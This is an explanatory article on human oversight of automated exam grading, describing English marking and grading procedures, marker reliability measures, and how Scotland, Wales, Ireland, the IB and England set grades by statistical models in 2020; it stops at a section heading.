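# Human oversight of automated student assessment: lessons from exam grading algorithm failures

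## What is being overseen when exams are graded?

Automated student assessment is the use of software to score students' work or set their grades. It ranges from machines that read multiple-choice sheets to large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text) that mark essays. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop this process. The subject drew wide public attention in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and several authorities set grades with statistical models. Some withdrew the results within days. Attention has since moved to software that scores students' writing.

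England is a useful example of how exams are ordinarily graded, because its regulator, Ofqual, publishes a good deal about the process. Students there take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Four exam boards set and mark the papers and award the grades. For summer 2025 Ofqual counted more than 1.3 million students, 17 million exam scripts, about 73,000 examiner contracts and roughly 6.5 million results.

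### From an answer to a grade

Marking gives a score to a student's answer, such as an essay in a history exam. Where examiners mark on screen, the exam board scans the script and often splits it up so that different people mark different questions. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), examiners don't know who the student is or which school they attend, and must first show on a sample of real answers that they can mark to the required standard. They use a mark scheme, which gives the right answer for a sum but usually describes several levels of quality for an essay. The examiner picks the level that fits the essay best, then an exact mark within it.

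The board checks examiners while they work. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a mark for each, and the board includes these "seeds" unannounced in every examiner's workload. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 Ofqual study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, put the typical share of seeds at about 5 per cent. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may have to stop and retrain, and the board may re-mark the answers they have already marked.

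Grading turns the scores into the grade on the certificate. The board adds up the student's marks and compares the total with the grade boundaries, the lowest totals that earn each grade. It can set the boundaries only after students have sat the exam, because nobody knows beforehand exactly how hard the paper will be. A harder paper gets lower boundaries. This is one form of standardisation, which means adjusting grades so that they mean the same across schools and years. Employers and universities need this because, as Leader's *Making the grade* points out, they may be comparing people who took the same qualification in different years or with different boards.

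Statistics already play a part in ordinary grading. Under the 2026 rules in Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and level 3 project outcome data*, statistical predictions indicate where grade boundaries should lie, and senior examiners judge whether the work at those marks is as good as the work of summer 2025. For coursework that teachers mark themselves, the board checks a sample from each school. If the teachers have been consistently too generous or too strict, the board adjusts the marks of every student at the school, including those outside the sample (Ofqual, 2026). A student's grade can therefore change because of other students' work, but the adjustment starts from the mark given to the student's own work.

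Small movements matter because so much depends on grade thresholds. *Need to know* (2018), an explainer in the teachers' magazine Tes, observed that a college place can depend on whether a student gets a 3 or a 4 in GCSE English. University places depend on A level grades in the same way. The admissions service advises universities to hold places open until 3 September 2026, and exam boards aim to finish urgent reviews by then. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, compares qualifications to a currency, which keeps its value only while people trust it. She cites the assessment scholar Newton, who observed that the public forgives random error in marking more readily than bias. This distinction matters for automation because a single program can make the same mistake on every script, whereas thousands of examiners make different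 ones.

### Three kinds of automation

A formula can set a grade without any new work from the student. England's 2020 algorithm, the Direct Centre Performance model, did this by combining a school's past results, its students' earlier attainment and teachers' rankings of those students. Such a formula predicts how a student would have done in an exam. The prediction may be badly wrong for one student even if the national pattern of grades is about right, and that student has no exam script to use as evidence against it.

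An automated scoring engine does start from the student's answer. The simplest engines apply a fixed rule, such as one mark for "oxygen" and none for anything else, and the principal examiner decides which misspellings count. More elaborate engines learn from answers that people have already scored. Some combine features that their designers chose, such as a measure of vocabulary. Others use neural networks, and even the designers cannot trace how these arrive at a mark. Engines have long scored essays in the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and in TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. Engines that learn from human marks can also learn the markers' prejudices. They suit school exams in England rather poorly because boards almost never reuse or pre-test a question, so there is no stock of marked answers to learn from when the exam takes place.

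A general-purpose model needs no such stock. The board would give a large language model the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, and ask for a score. One system could then serve every subject, which is a large part of the attraction. The drawback, in Williamson's comparison, is less control over where the marks come from. Nobody at the exam board knows exactly what text the model was trained on, the same answer may get a different mark on a second run, and the supplier may update the model without notice. A classic engine built on chosen features would give the same answer the same mark each time. Only testing can show how accurate either kind has become.

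### Where people can step in

People can intervene before results come out by approving the design. In a normal year, this covers the question paper, the mark scheme, the grade boundaries and the results as a whole. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2018 GCSE, AS and A level exams* (2018), the regulator meets the exam boards before results day to review the emerging grades, and can order a board that is out of line with the others to change its award. Oversight of a predictive formula depends almost entirely on this stage, because there is no marking to watch and any error the designers and the regulator miss goes straight into the grades. Approving a general-purpose model provides less assurance than it appears to if the model can change afterwards.

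People can check individual scores during marking. Seeding does this for human examiners, and a board could do the same with software. If a person reviews every machine mark, the board saves no labour, and seeing the machine's mark first may sway the reviewer's judgement. Having a person and the machine mark separately, with a senior examiner reviewing disagreements, removes that influence, but the board still pays for a full round of human marking. Checking only a sample is cheaper, but Williamson asks, without answering, whether the board must re-mark everything when a checker finds a bad mark that nobody can explain. She also cites legal scholars who hold that software is the real decision-maker wherever a person approves its output without scrutiny. Ofqual's rules, as she describes them, do not allow AI to be the sole marker.

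After results are released, students depend on reviews and appeals. In England, a school can ask the exam board to review the marking and, if still dissatisfied, can appeal first to the board and finally to Ofqual, which looks only at procedure. Schools cannot appeal against the board's grade boundaries. Most boards accept requests only from schools, so a student usually has to persuade the school first.

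A review is also narrower than many families probably expect. The reviewer corrects addition errors and plain mistakes but does not mark the answer afresh. An essay's original mark stands if a trained examiner could reasonably have given it, even if the reviewer would have chosen another. For summer 2025, Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* counted 389,730 requests for GCSE and 101,100 for A level. Wales has its own regulator, Qualifications Wales, whose report of the same title gives percentages, which are easier to interpret. Schools challenged 1.4 per cent of that summer's GCSE grades, and 0.3 per cent of all grades changed.

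All of this requires a marked script. There were no exams in 2020 and 2021, so there were no reviews of marking, as Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2024) records.

### How far human markers agree

Rhead and colleagues give a better standard for judging a marking machine than an imaginary examiner who is always right. They took 16.4 million marks from the summer 2017 exams, nearly all of them on seeds, and compared each with the "definitive" mark that senior examiners had set for the same answer. For each question, they calculated the average gap between the two marks and how widely the gaps varied. They combined these figures across all the questions in a qualification to get a bell curve of how far a student's total might differ from the definitive total. They then calculated how much of the curve fell within the same grade, and averaged the result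 over the marks that real students had received.

The chance of getting the senior examiners' grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since sums have a single right answer, unlike essays. Part comes from the spacing of the grade boundaries, since a disagreement of a mark or two is more likely to change the grade when the boundaries are close together.

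For history, Rhead and colleagues published a chart but no figure for the whole qualification. In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who campaigns on the reliability of grades, read the chart as showing about 56 per cent for history and about 74 per cent for economics. The history figure looks plausible. The researchers set one warning threshold for single history papers at 0.459, which is 0.05 below the subject's average, so the average for a single paper was about 0.51. Whole qualifications do somewhat better than single papers because harsh and lenient marks partly cancel out.

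These figures come from a model, and its assumptions could bias them in either direction. The model treats an examiner's errors on different questions as unrelated and computer-marked items as perfectly marked. Some examiners may have remembered a seed from an earlier encounter, which would make marking look more accurate than it was. If the boards picked unusually tricky answers as seeds, marking would look less accurate than it was.

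Sherwood weighted the subjects by their numbers of students and concluded that about one grade in four is "wrong". He describes the study as a double-marking of whole exams, which it was not, but that matters less to his argument than what he means by "wrong". Ofqual replied, according to Tes, that a different mark need not be an error: if senior examiners give a sociology answer 18 out of 25, another examiner might be able to justify 17 or 19. Sherwood agrees that marks are fuzzy in this way, but objects that a student on 54, with the boundary at 55, gets the lower grade because of who happened to mark the script. Both points hold, so a grade may depend partly on luck even when the marking is competent. A review will not help, since it leaves every defensible mark unchanged.

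The standard for judging grading software therefore differs by subject. Software that gave the same grade as senior examiners 60% of the time would do about as well as human examiners in history, but far worse than them in mathematics.

### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two markers give the same mark or grade. Agreement within one mark or one grade also counts cases in which they differ by one, and it makes marking look much more consistent. Every qualification that Rhead and colleagues studied scored above 0.95 for agreement within one grade, including the one that scored 0.52 for exact agreement. For questions worth six marks, they found international studies with exact agreement between 46 and 75 per cent, and agreement within one mark between 87 and 98 per cent. English examiners were broadly within those ranges or above them.

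Neither measure allows for luck. Two markers who give most essays a middling mark will often coincide without having noticed the same things. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common statistic in research on automated marking, corrects for this and also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that got mark $i$ from one marker and mark $j$ from the other. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each marker kept the same overall proportion of each mark but assigned them at random. The numerator is thus the average squared gap between the two markers, and the denominator is the average squared gap expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

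In a hypothetical example, a human examiner marks ten answers to a two-mark question, giving three answers 0, four 1 and three 2. Machine A differs from the examiner by one mark on three answers, raising a 0 to 1, raising a 1 to 2 and lowering a 2 to 1. Machine B gives the same marks as Machine A, except that it lowers the 2 to 0 instead of 1. Machine C gives every answer 1.

| | Exact agreement | Within one mark | Average squared gap | Gap expected by chance | Kappa |
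|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 70% | 100% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Machine B | 70% | 90% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| Machine C | 40% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A and B have the same rate of exact agreement, even though B gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. C did not use the answers at all and still has perfect agreement within one mark. Kappa is different for each of the three.

A high overall kappa still does not show which students are harmed by the disagreements. Two human examiners differ largely because of their individual quirks. Guidance from the American testing organisation ETS, which Williamson cites, warns that a machine may also differ from human markers systematically, for instance by reacting more strongly to spelling. The harm could then fall mostly on one group of students while the overall kappa stayed high. To detect this, researchers have to compare the average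 gap between human and machine marks across groups.

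## How did Scotland, Wales, Ireland and the International Baccalaureate set grades in 2020?

England, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and the International Baccalaureate (IB), which awards a school-leaving diploma in many countries, all cancelled their summer exams in 2020 and adjusted teachers' judgements with statistics. England's model relied mainly on a school's past results to decide how many of each grade the school got, and on its teachers' rankings to decide which students got them. The other systems used school history to different degrees, so comparing them gives some idea of which faults came from using that history.

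| System | What went in | Part played by school history | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Teachers' estimated grades, rank orders | Set the range of results a school could have without adjustment | Odd results for unusual classes; larger cuts for poorer pupils |
| Wales (A level) | Marks from exams taken a year earlier, rank orders | Used only where a school's students had no such marks | A student's grade could fall below what their own marks suggested |
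| IB | Coursework marks, predicted grades | An adjustment for each school | Hard to trace without the formula |
| Ireland | Teachers' estimated percentage marks, rank orders, each class's earlier exam results | Removed six days before results | Three coding errors |

### Scotland

Scotland's exam body, the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), started from the grades teachers estimated for their students. The SQA said in *2020 Qualifications* (2020), a set of answers for teachers, that it would also use rank orders, schools' past results and past estimates, and students' earlier attainment.

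To decide whether a school's estimates should stand, SQA compared them with the school's results over the previous four years and looked for schools "significantly outwith" (well outside) their usual pattern, as Tes (2020) reported. According to the review the Scottish Government later published, SQA allowed each school a range of results based on its record, then widened the range by two "ventiles", or twentieths, in each direction. A school entering students for a course for the first time had no record to compare, so it kept its estimates. In England, a school's estimated grades hardly counted unless the class was small.

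SQA thought the estimates needed correcting because they would have given grades A to C to 88.8 per cent of entries at Higher, the main exam for university entrance. It changed a quarter of all the estimates, mostly downwards, as Tes reported in *SQA chief* (2020). SQA's chief executive, Fiona Robertson, attributed part of the gap to teachers' optimism.

The cuts were uneven. An email that Schools Week's John Dickens (2021) obtained under freedom of information law sets out the Labour Party's case that the model had reduced disadvantaged pupils' Higher results at more than double the rate for better-off pupils. An accurate correction could also have produced this gap if poorer pupils' teachers had overestimated by more, so it doesn't prove that these pupils got worse grades than they would have got in an exam. But it is impossible to tell from a school's past results whether a teacher was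 optimistic or a class was unusually good. At a school with weak past results, SQA's method would have lowered the grades in either case.

*SQA results day 2020* (Tes, 2020) summarised an analysis by Guy Nason, a statistician at Imperial College London, who made a related objection. He thought grading should resemble a driving test, which people pass or fail on their own driving. In a national exam, other students affect a student's grade only slightly, through the grade boundaries. Under SQA's method, a student's grade could change because of what other students and teachers at the same school had done.

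Ministers soon ordered SQA to award the schools' estimates instead, and the Scottish Government commissioned an independent review from the University of Stirling. Priestley, Shapira and colleagues (2020) had about six weeks to produce *Rapid Review of National Qualifications Experience 2020*. They interviewed 109 people, including teachers, students and SQA staff, and read government and SQA emails. They found that everyone involved had acted with integrity in a situation with no easy solution, and that the statistical method had produced anomalies, especially for individual students and for particular subjects within a school.

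From April onwards, people repeatedly warned that relying on past results could be unfair to some groups. The reviewers thought that SQA and the government gave these warnings too little weight until late in the process. Many interviewees believed that SQA had missed chances to have local authorities check unusual patterns before results day. A local official might know, for instance, that a school had a new physics teacher or an exceptional year group. The usual rules on who may hold which data, though sensible in a normal year, seem to have made the problems harder to anticipate.

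The review is much stronger on these decisions than on the statistics. Priestley and colleagues did not have access to the algorithm or the anonymised data. The government told them that SQA was unlikely to release the data in time, and they lacked the resources and ethical clearance to pursue it. They based some of their findings about the anomalies on accounts from head teachers and local authorities, and could not say how many students had lost a grade for no good reason. They recommended an independent study with full access. The schools' estimates were not a consistent standard for comparison either, because schools had used different kinds of evidence and checked their estimates in different ways.

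### Wales

Many Welsh A level students already had exam marks from their course in 2020, because most sit AS papers after the first year and these count for 40 per cent of the A level. In England, AS results no longer counted towards the A level. Almost 96 per cent of the 2,000 Welsh entrants for A level history in summer 2020 had sat all their AS papers the summer before, according to WJEC's *Awarding grades for the June 2020 examination series* (2020), the Welsh exam board's account of its method.

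WJEC tested how accurately four methods predicted the grades that students achieved in 2019. The first was equivalent to England's Direct Centre Performance model, the second relied on AS marks, the third combined the two, and the fourth used a regression on AS marks and GCSE results that allowed for differences between schools. The second method, based on AS marks, was the most accurate.

This is the closest to a direct comparison between school history and students' own exam marks, though WJEC did not report how much better the winning method did. The test also made all four methods look better than they were. WJEC had no teacher rankings from earlier years, so for the final test it ranked students by the marks they went on to get. Teachers couldn't have ranked them so accurately, and WJEC acknowledged that its testing could not account for poor rankings.

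AS marks also predicted A level results better in some subjects than in others. Their overall correlation with the final A level mark was 0.846, partly because they count towards it. Their correlation with marks on the second-year papers alone ranged from 0.386 to 0.723 across the larger subjects. In biology, marks on the different papers were generally correlated, but the music papers tested different skills, and marks on one were a poor predictor of marks on another.

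The calculation began with each student's AS total. If the student had planned to resit a paper, WJEC added the improvement that resitters usually achieve, from about 2 per cent of the maximum mark for someone with an A to 18 per cent for someone who had failed. It then expressed the total as a z-score, $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. For each paper that the student had not been able to sit, it estimated a mark:

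$$\text{estimated mark} = m + z \times s$$

Here $m$ is the average mark on that paper in 2017 to 2019 and $s$ is the standard deviation. If the average was 60 and the standard deviation 10, a student 1.5 standard deviations above average at AS would get an estimate of 75. WJEC added the estimates to the AS marks and set the total needed for each grade so that the national results were roughly what it wanted.

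The totals determined how many of each grade a school got, but WJEC then gave out those grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the students. If three students' AS marks led to totals worth an A, a B and a D, and their teacher ranked the student with the A last, that student got the D. The teacher may have had good reason, since a student can stop working after a strong first year. But if the teacher had misjudged, the student lost three grades despite having the best exam marks in the class.

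When the model gave some resitting students a lower grade than their existing marks would have earned, WJEC used the marks instead, which broke the rank order. The day before results came out, the Welsh Government went further and promised that no student's A level grade would be lower than their AS grade. Within days it abandoned the calculated grades.

Schools' past results played only a small part in Welsh A level grades. WJEC used England's approach at the few schools where no student had enough AS marks, and for the AS grades of students a year younger, who had no earlier papers to base grades on.

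Many Welsh students were bound to be disappointed whichever method WJEC used. Schools had estimated an A or A* for 39.4 per cent of 18-year-olds' entries, compared with 26.4 per cent awarded in 2019. WJEC initially aimed for results somewhat above those of 2019. To match them exactly, it would have had to lower a third of the A and A* estimates.

WJEC had a group of its own staff check the proposed results in each subject. They saw the results broken down by age, gender and type of school where the data allowed, and how far each school's grades had moved from its estimates. Some groups sent in comments instead of meeting. The director who chaired the groups also signed off the results, and then the regulator, Qualifications Wales, gave final approval. The groups could have noticed a strange result for a school, but the evidence WJEC listed for them did not compare each student's grade with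 that student's own AS marks.

### The International Baccalaureate

The IB had some finished work to mark because its students complete coursework in most subjects. Teachers normally mark this coursework and IB examiners check a sample, but in 2020 the examiners marked all of it. The IB combined these marks with teachers' predicted grades and an adjustment for "school context", which drew on how accurate a school's past predictions had been and how its students' exam results had compared with their coursework.

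This method used school history less harshly than England's did. In principle, it did not mark down a school with modest results if the school's predictions had been accurate. But a student could still lose marks because earlier students at the school had done worse in exams than in coursework, even if that student would have done better in the exams.

It is unclear how often this happened, because the IB described the factors it used but never published the full formula or the adjustment for each school. Students whose grades were far below their predicted grades therefore couldn't tell whether the cause was their coursework, their school's record or a mistake in the calculation. In August the IB raised some grades and lowered none.

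### Ireland

Irish teachers ranked their students and also gave each one an estimated percentage mark. The marks showed how far apart students were, which grades and ranks alone do not, so the model could take into account that one student was 20 marks ahead of the next. The model adjusted the marks using several other sources, including national results from earlier years and the class's results in the Junior Cycle, a set of exams taken midway through secondary school.

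The original design also included each school's results in the Leaving Certificate, the final school exam, from 2017 to 2019. The government removed them on 1 September, after a row in the United Kingdom over grades based on such data and six days before Irish students got their grades. According to the Department of Education and Skills' *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020), the minister, Norma Foley, had noted criticism elsewhere that using such data could be unfair to students at disadvantaged schools. The model would also rely less on past national results. It still assessed each class as a group, but used those students' own earlier results instead of their predecessors'.

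Ireland's education department found no sign that the final model disadvantaged schools in poorer areas, and reported that the attainment gap had narrowed. *One in five Higher Level grades reduced* (The Journal, 2020) reported that standardisation lowered a fifth of Higher Level grades by one grade and left 77 per cent unchanged. About a quarter of estimates also changed in Scotland, so the number of changes can't fully explain why Ireland kept its system and Scotland dropped its own.

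Ireland also let grades rise. The OECD's *Implementation of Ireland's Leaving Certificate 2020-21* (2023) reports that the average student score was 87.9 out of 140 in 2019. Schools' estimates would have raised it to 95.7, and standardisation reduced that only to 94.5, leaving about 85 per cent of the increase in place.

On paper, oversight was extensive. One group ran the standardisation and a programme board supervised it. A steering committee of six independent members reported to the minister, a research centre checked the data, and a former head of SQA served as external reviewer. On 22 September, Foley told the Oireachtas (2020), Ireland's parliament, that the model had been subject to "a high degree of human oversight". Polymetrika, the Canadian company that had written the software, found a serious mistake in it the same day, going by the dates in The Journal's *Students mistakenly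 awarded higher grades may have 'squeezed out' others from college* (2020).

The program should have judged how strong a class was by combining each student's Junior Cycle results in Irish, English and mathematics with their two best other subjects, but it used their two weakest instead. Foley told the Oireachtas in October 2020 that the error was in one line of code out of 50,000. The error lowered some grades and raised others, presumably because it made a class whose students had very uneven results across subjects look weaker than it was, compared with a class whose students had consistent results.

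While correcting this, the Department found that the program had also counted a civics course it was meant to ignore, with negligible effect. The Department then hired ETS, an American testing organisation, to examine the code. ETS found that when a student had not taken one of the three core subjects, the program wrongly used the student's next best subject instead of a national average. This mainly concerned students with special educational needs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Further errors discovered with Leaving Cert code during review*. ETS also found a discrepancy in how the program treated marks close to 0 or 100 per cent, but it made no meaningful difference.

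The corrections raised 6,870 grades for 6,100 students, about one in ten, at 614 of the 741 schools and exam centres, according to the Department of Education and Skills' *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD* (3 October 2020). Foley told the Oireachtas later that month that 485 of these students had received a new college offer. The Irish Times' *Leaving Cert Q&A* reported that about 7,943 other grades had been too high, and the Department let them stand.

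Many overseers missed this error because the Department's checks were poorly suited to finding it. Before results day, the Department had checked that data moved correctly from one stage to the next. It had also compared the results in each subject, and for boys and girls and richer and poorer schools, with those of earlier years, as Foley explained to the Oireachtas in October 2020. These were sensible checks for bias, but the wrong grades made up less than 4 per cent of the total, and roughly as many were too high as too low, so the averages would have looked normal. Working out the Junior Cycle scores of a few classes by hand would probably have exposed the error at once.

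Officials blamed the pressure they were under. Harold Hislop, the Department's chief inspector, told a parliamentary committee that the Department had tried to find extra experts as cover, but the agencies that could have supplied them were busy with their own grading systems (*Dept of Education officials say it was 'impossible' to get staff*, The Journal, 2020). That may well be true of the summer, but in the autumn ETS needed only a few days to find another error, even though it looked at only part of the code. The following year, ETS rebuilt the model in a different programming language, and a British research foundation checked the new code.

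### School history or weak checking?

In Scotland, using school history to adjust grades lowered a good class's results when earlier classes had done worse, and this would have happened even with flawless code. Someone who knew the school could have caught some of these cases, so weak checking made the harm worse but didn't cause it. Poorer pupils' grades were cut more, probably partly because of school history and partly because of generous estimates, but Priestley and colleagues didn't have the data to separate the two.

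Ireland's wrong grades came from weak checking of how the model handled students' own earlier results. Schools' past results were not the cause, because the government had removed them from the model six days before grades were issued. That late change may have contributed to the errors, though officials did not blame it.

The odd grades in Wales had yet another cause. WJEC calculated a set of grades for each school as a whole, then used the teachers' ranking to assign them to students. A student could therefore lose out because of classmates, even though the school's past results played no part. Outsiders can't tell which of these causes lay behind the odd grades in the IB.

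None of this shows which system gave the most accurate grades, because most of the students never sat the exams. WJEC's tests suggest that students' own earlier marks, where they exist, are a better basis for grades than their school's record. Ireland had no marks as good as these to use. The OECD pointed out that when schools closed in March 2020, Ireland's final-year students had not yet completed any of the assessments that counted towards their certificate.

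## Who could have stopped England's algorithm before results day?

From mid-March 2020 until A level results came out on 13 August, Ofqual and the government prepared the Direct Centre Performance model, which relied mainly on schools' past results and teachers' rankings. Ofqual abandoned it four days after those results. Only the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, and Ofqual's board could have stopped it before results day. Exam boards, schools, statisticians and MPs could only object, and some did.

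### What ministers and Ofqual knew in March

On 16 March, before the government cancelled the exams, the Department for Education sent Williamson a paper on the options for the summer. In it, officials warned that adjusting teachers' estimates would probably lower them overall and might provoke "a high level of challenge". Oldroyd (2025) quotes this warning in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, which she gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

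The next day Ofqual sent the department a fuller note, which it later described in its statement to the inquiry (Ofqual, 2025). The note outlined most of the eventual system and listed most of the eventual complaints. Some students always do much better or worse than their school expects, and because the adjustment could not allow for them, some would probably be "unfairly disadvantaged". Very small classes might be impossible to adjust fairly. Students would have no obvious way to appeal. People might also think Ofqual had ignored teachers and marked students down because of the previous year's results, which would be hard to defend in public.

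Both statements come from organisations explaining their own conduct, but they draw on emails and minutes from the time, which are unflattering to both organisations.

Ofqual had also suggested something more modest, a school leaving certificate with teachers' estimated grades and a short commentary. It thought the public might trust this more than adjusted grades. The certificate was among six options in the department's first draft for Williamson, but it was not one of the three main options in the final paper.

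Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that Ofqual's first preference had been socially distanced exams, then delayed exams, then a teacher certificate. In his account, quoted in Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), Williamson then announced calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further. But Ofqual's own options paper, sent on 16 March, listed statistically adjusted estimates as the fallback if exams became impossible. According to Oldroyd, Williamson also told Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, on 18 March that he was moving to "moderated assessment", a few hours before he announced the cancellation. That hardly amounted to consultation. The department has found no record of exactly how the government reached the decision to cancel.

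### The instruction on national results

On 31 March Williamson sent Ofqual a formal direction, the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*. He asked Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years", meaning that about as many students as usual should get each grade.

By law, Ofqual had to take the direction into account but did not have to follow it. Ofqual's board met on 1 April to decide how much weight to give it and agreed to follow it. The direction was close to what Ofqual already existed to do. Its legal duties include keeping standards consistent over time and promoting public confidence in qualifications. Ofqual told the inquiry that these duties sometimes conflict, and that when consistent standards lead to results the public dislikes, its role is to explain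 them. An organisation that thinks this way will probably treat the prospect of public anger as a communication problem rather than a reason to look at the grades again.

Ministers had serious reasons for wanting to hold grades down. A large rise could have made the 2020 grades less credible and put students from other years at a disadvantage when competing for the same places. The estimates schools submitted in June turned out to be generous. According to Ofqual's report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, they would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent.

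Williamson could have issued a new direction at any point, and his department was close enough to the work to know what was going on. The schools minister, Nick Gibb, had weekly meetings with Ofqual, and officials saw drafts of its documents and could observe its expert group. A briefing for a cross-government meeting on 1 May listed the risks of widespread dissatisfaction with the grades and of bias against some groups. Collier reported to her board that those at the meeting supported Ofqual's plans and considered them fair and robust. Oldroyd says that the department was reassured by the panel of experts overseeing the model. So the board followed ministers on what the grades should look like nationally, while ministers relied on Ofqual and its experts to make sure the method was sound.

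### How Ofqual's board settled on the model

The expert group included assessment researchers, a former exam board chief executive and people from schools, the university admissions service and the Treasury. According to a paper for its first meeting, in early April, some students would get the wrong grade under any method. One option in the paper was to protect them by making the results more generous overall, which would give many others higher grades than they would have earned. The group generally preferred results close to those of earlier years, partly for the sake of students who would take their exams in 2021. Ireland was more willing to accept generous results, and let most of the rise in its teachers' estimates stand.

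Ofqual consulted the public from 15 to 29 April. It described two approaches: trust a school's estimates unless the statistics contradicted them, or rely mainly on the statistics and use the school's rank order to decide who got which grade. Ofqual recommended relying on the statistics. It argued that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their exact grades, and that schools with honest estimates would otherwise lose out to schools with generous ones.

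Of the 12,623 people and organisations that responded to the consultation, 89 per cent agreed with the general aims, but only 54 per cent agreed that emphasising a school's past results was fairest. Students and parents were more cautious than schools. This was a fairly weak mandate, and it was only for a principle. Ofqual had not yet chosen a model, so nobody could see how it would affect a particular student. The target for national results was never really open to discussion either. Ofqual (2020) wrote to Williamson on the day the consultation opened that the responses would inform its choices as it took account of his direction.

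Ofqual's board took its main decisions on 13 May. It gave more weight to schools' past results than to their estimates, with exceptions for small classes. It moved transparency and simplicity to the end of its list of aims to avoid ranking simplicity above accuracy. It decided to consult the exam boards, but not the public, on the final details of the model. Michelle Meadows, an Ofqual director, was to make the final decisions in discussion with Mike Cresswell, who chaired the expert group. Cresswell also sat on Ofqual's board, so he was advising on the model, helping to settle it and overseeing it at the same time.

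On 1 June the expert group saw tests of eleven versions, in which the Direct Centre Performance models had predicted past grades best. Two days later the board adopted the approach, on the explicit condition that it would reconsider if it later heard of "any significant technical or equalities issues". It isn't clear that a few thousand baffling individual grades would have met that condition. On 24 June the board discussed the risk that students would see their results as inaccurate or unfair, and the safeguard it considered was an extra round of exams in the autumn.

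### Exam boards and schools

The exam boards ran the calculations, so they were well placed to notice strange results, but they had little power to act on them. Ofqual's rules, in force from 11 June, required them to issue calculated grades.

Cambridge Assessment, which runs the exam board OCR, had more influence than most. The Key's *Exam board ‘proposed algorithm – then raised concerns’*, a short notice for school governors, reports that Cambridge Assessment submitted the approach that Ofqual chose and developed, and later raised concerns. The notice does not say what the concerns were or when Cambridge Assessment raised them, so it is hard to judge whether Ofqual could still have acted on them.

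On 19 May, two weeks before the board adopted the model, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment wrote a working paper on how fast-improving schools could appeal, since the model might not recognise their progress. Ofqual's directors saw practical problems, such as the lack of suitable test results at some schools. Only about half of schools had data for one set of aptitude tests that Ofqual examined as possible evidence. Oates's paper is evidence that Cambridge Assessment foresaw the model's difficulty with improving schools, but not that it asked Ofqual to give up the model.

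Schools had information everyone else lacked. A head of maths might know that this year's class was the best in a decade, or that one student had improved a great deal since Christmas. Schools could respond to the consultation, and some academy trusts, which run groups of schools, told Ofqual they disagreed with the approach. But the arrangements Ofqual described to the inquiry gave schools no chance to check the calculated grades and query any that looked odd before students saw them.

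Ofqual also told schools to keep their estimates and rankings confidential until results day, and the board wanted inappropriate disclosure investigated as possible malpractice. The department had reasonably worried that parents would pressure teachers, but confidentiality also meant that students couldn't object to a low estimate or ranking while there was still time to correct it.

### Statisticians and MPs

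The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, tried to get involved early. Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* says that the Society wrote to Ofqual in April about the difficulties of the task. The Society's *RSS statement on grade adjustment in UK exams in 2020* (2020) dates its offer of help to May. Its president, Ashby, and a vice-president, Witherspoon, wrote in a letter of 14 August that they had thought Ofqual's expert group had too few members from outside government and the exam regulators, and had suggested adding two distinguished Fellows. Ofqual replied that it could consider the Fellows only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, whose terms the Society found unacceptable.

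The two sides still disagreed about those terms after the results were out. Civil Service World reported that the agreement would have silenced the experts for five years. Taylor replied on 21 August that the Society had misdescribed the restrictions and caused "widespread misunderstanding and suspicion". Ofqual (2020) published his letter with the agreement. Taylor pointed out that the Society had raised its concerns by email and had received assurances on 3 July about the purpose of the contract. Even if adequate, those assurances came a month after the board had adopted the model.

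It is unclear whether two more statisticians would have changed the outcome. In a public statement on 6 August, a week before the results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) objected to an approach based mainly on rankings and schools' past performance, and wanted Ofqual to consider individual adjustments. It also said that rankings are especially uncertain for students in the middle of a class. In April, Ofqual's experts had discussed adjusting individual students' grades but thought this risked reading too much into the statistics. The two statisticians would therefore have been reopening an argument that the group had largely settled. They might at least have persuaded Ofqual to be more open about how uncertain each grade was.

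The MPs on the Education Committee published *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) on 11 July, after schools had sent in their estimates and a month before the results. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon (2020), wrote on 12 August that it had found significant concerns about fairness, transparency and accessibility, and that the system risked discriminating against disadvantaged young people. Halfon was a Conservative criticising his own party's government, so this was more than routine opposition. But a select committee can only question and recommend. The committee published the official response to its report on 24 September, six weeks after the A level results.

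These critics could not examine the model in full. Ofqual had published the principles in the spring but released its technical report only on results day. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's March 2021 review, reports that the UK's exam regulators held back the details because they were short of time, did not want to make students anxious, and feared that schools would change their estimates if they knew the method. In England, about 96 per cent of the estimates had arrived by 17 June, so this last concern should have eased by late June. Ofqual could probably have shown outside statisticians a nearly finished method then, several weeks before results day.

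### Was the problem a lack of information?

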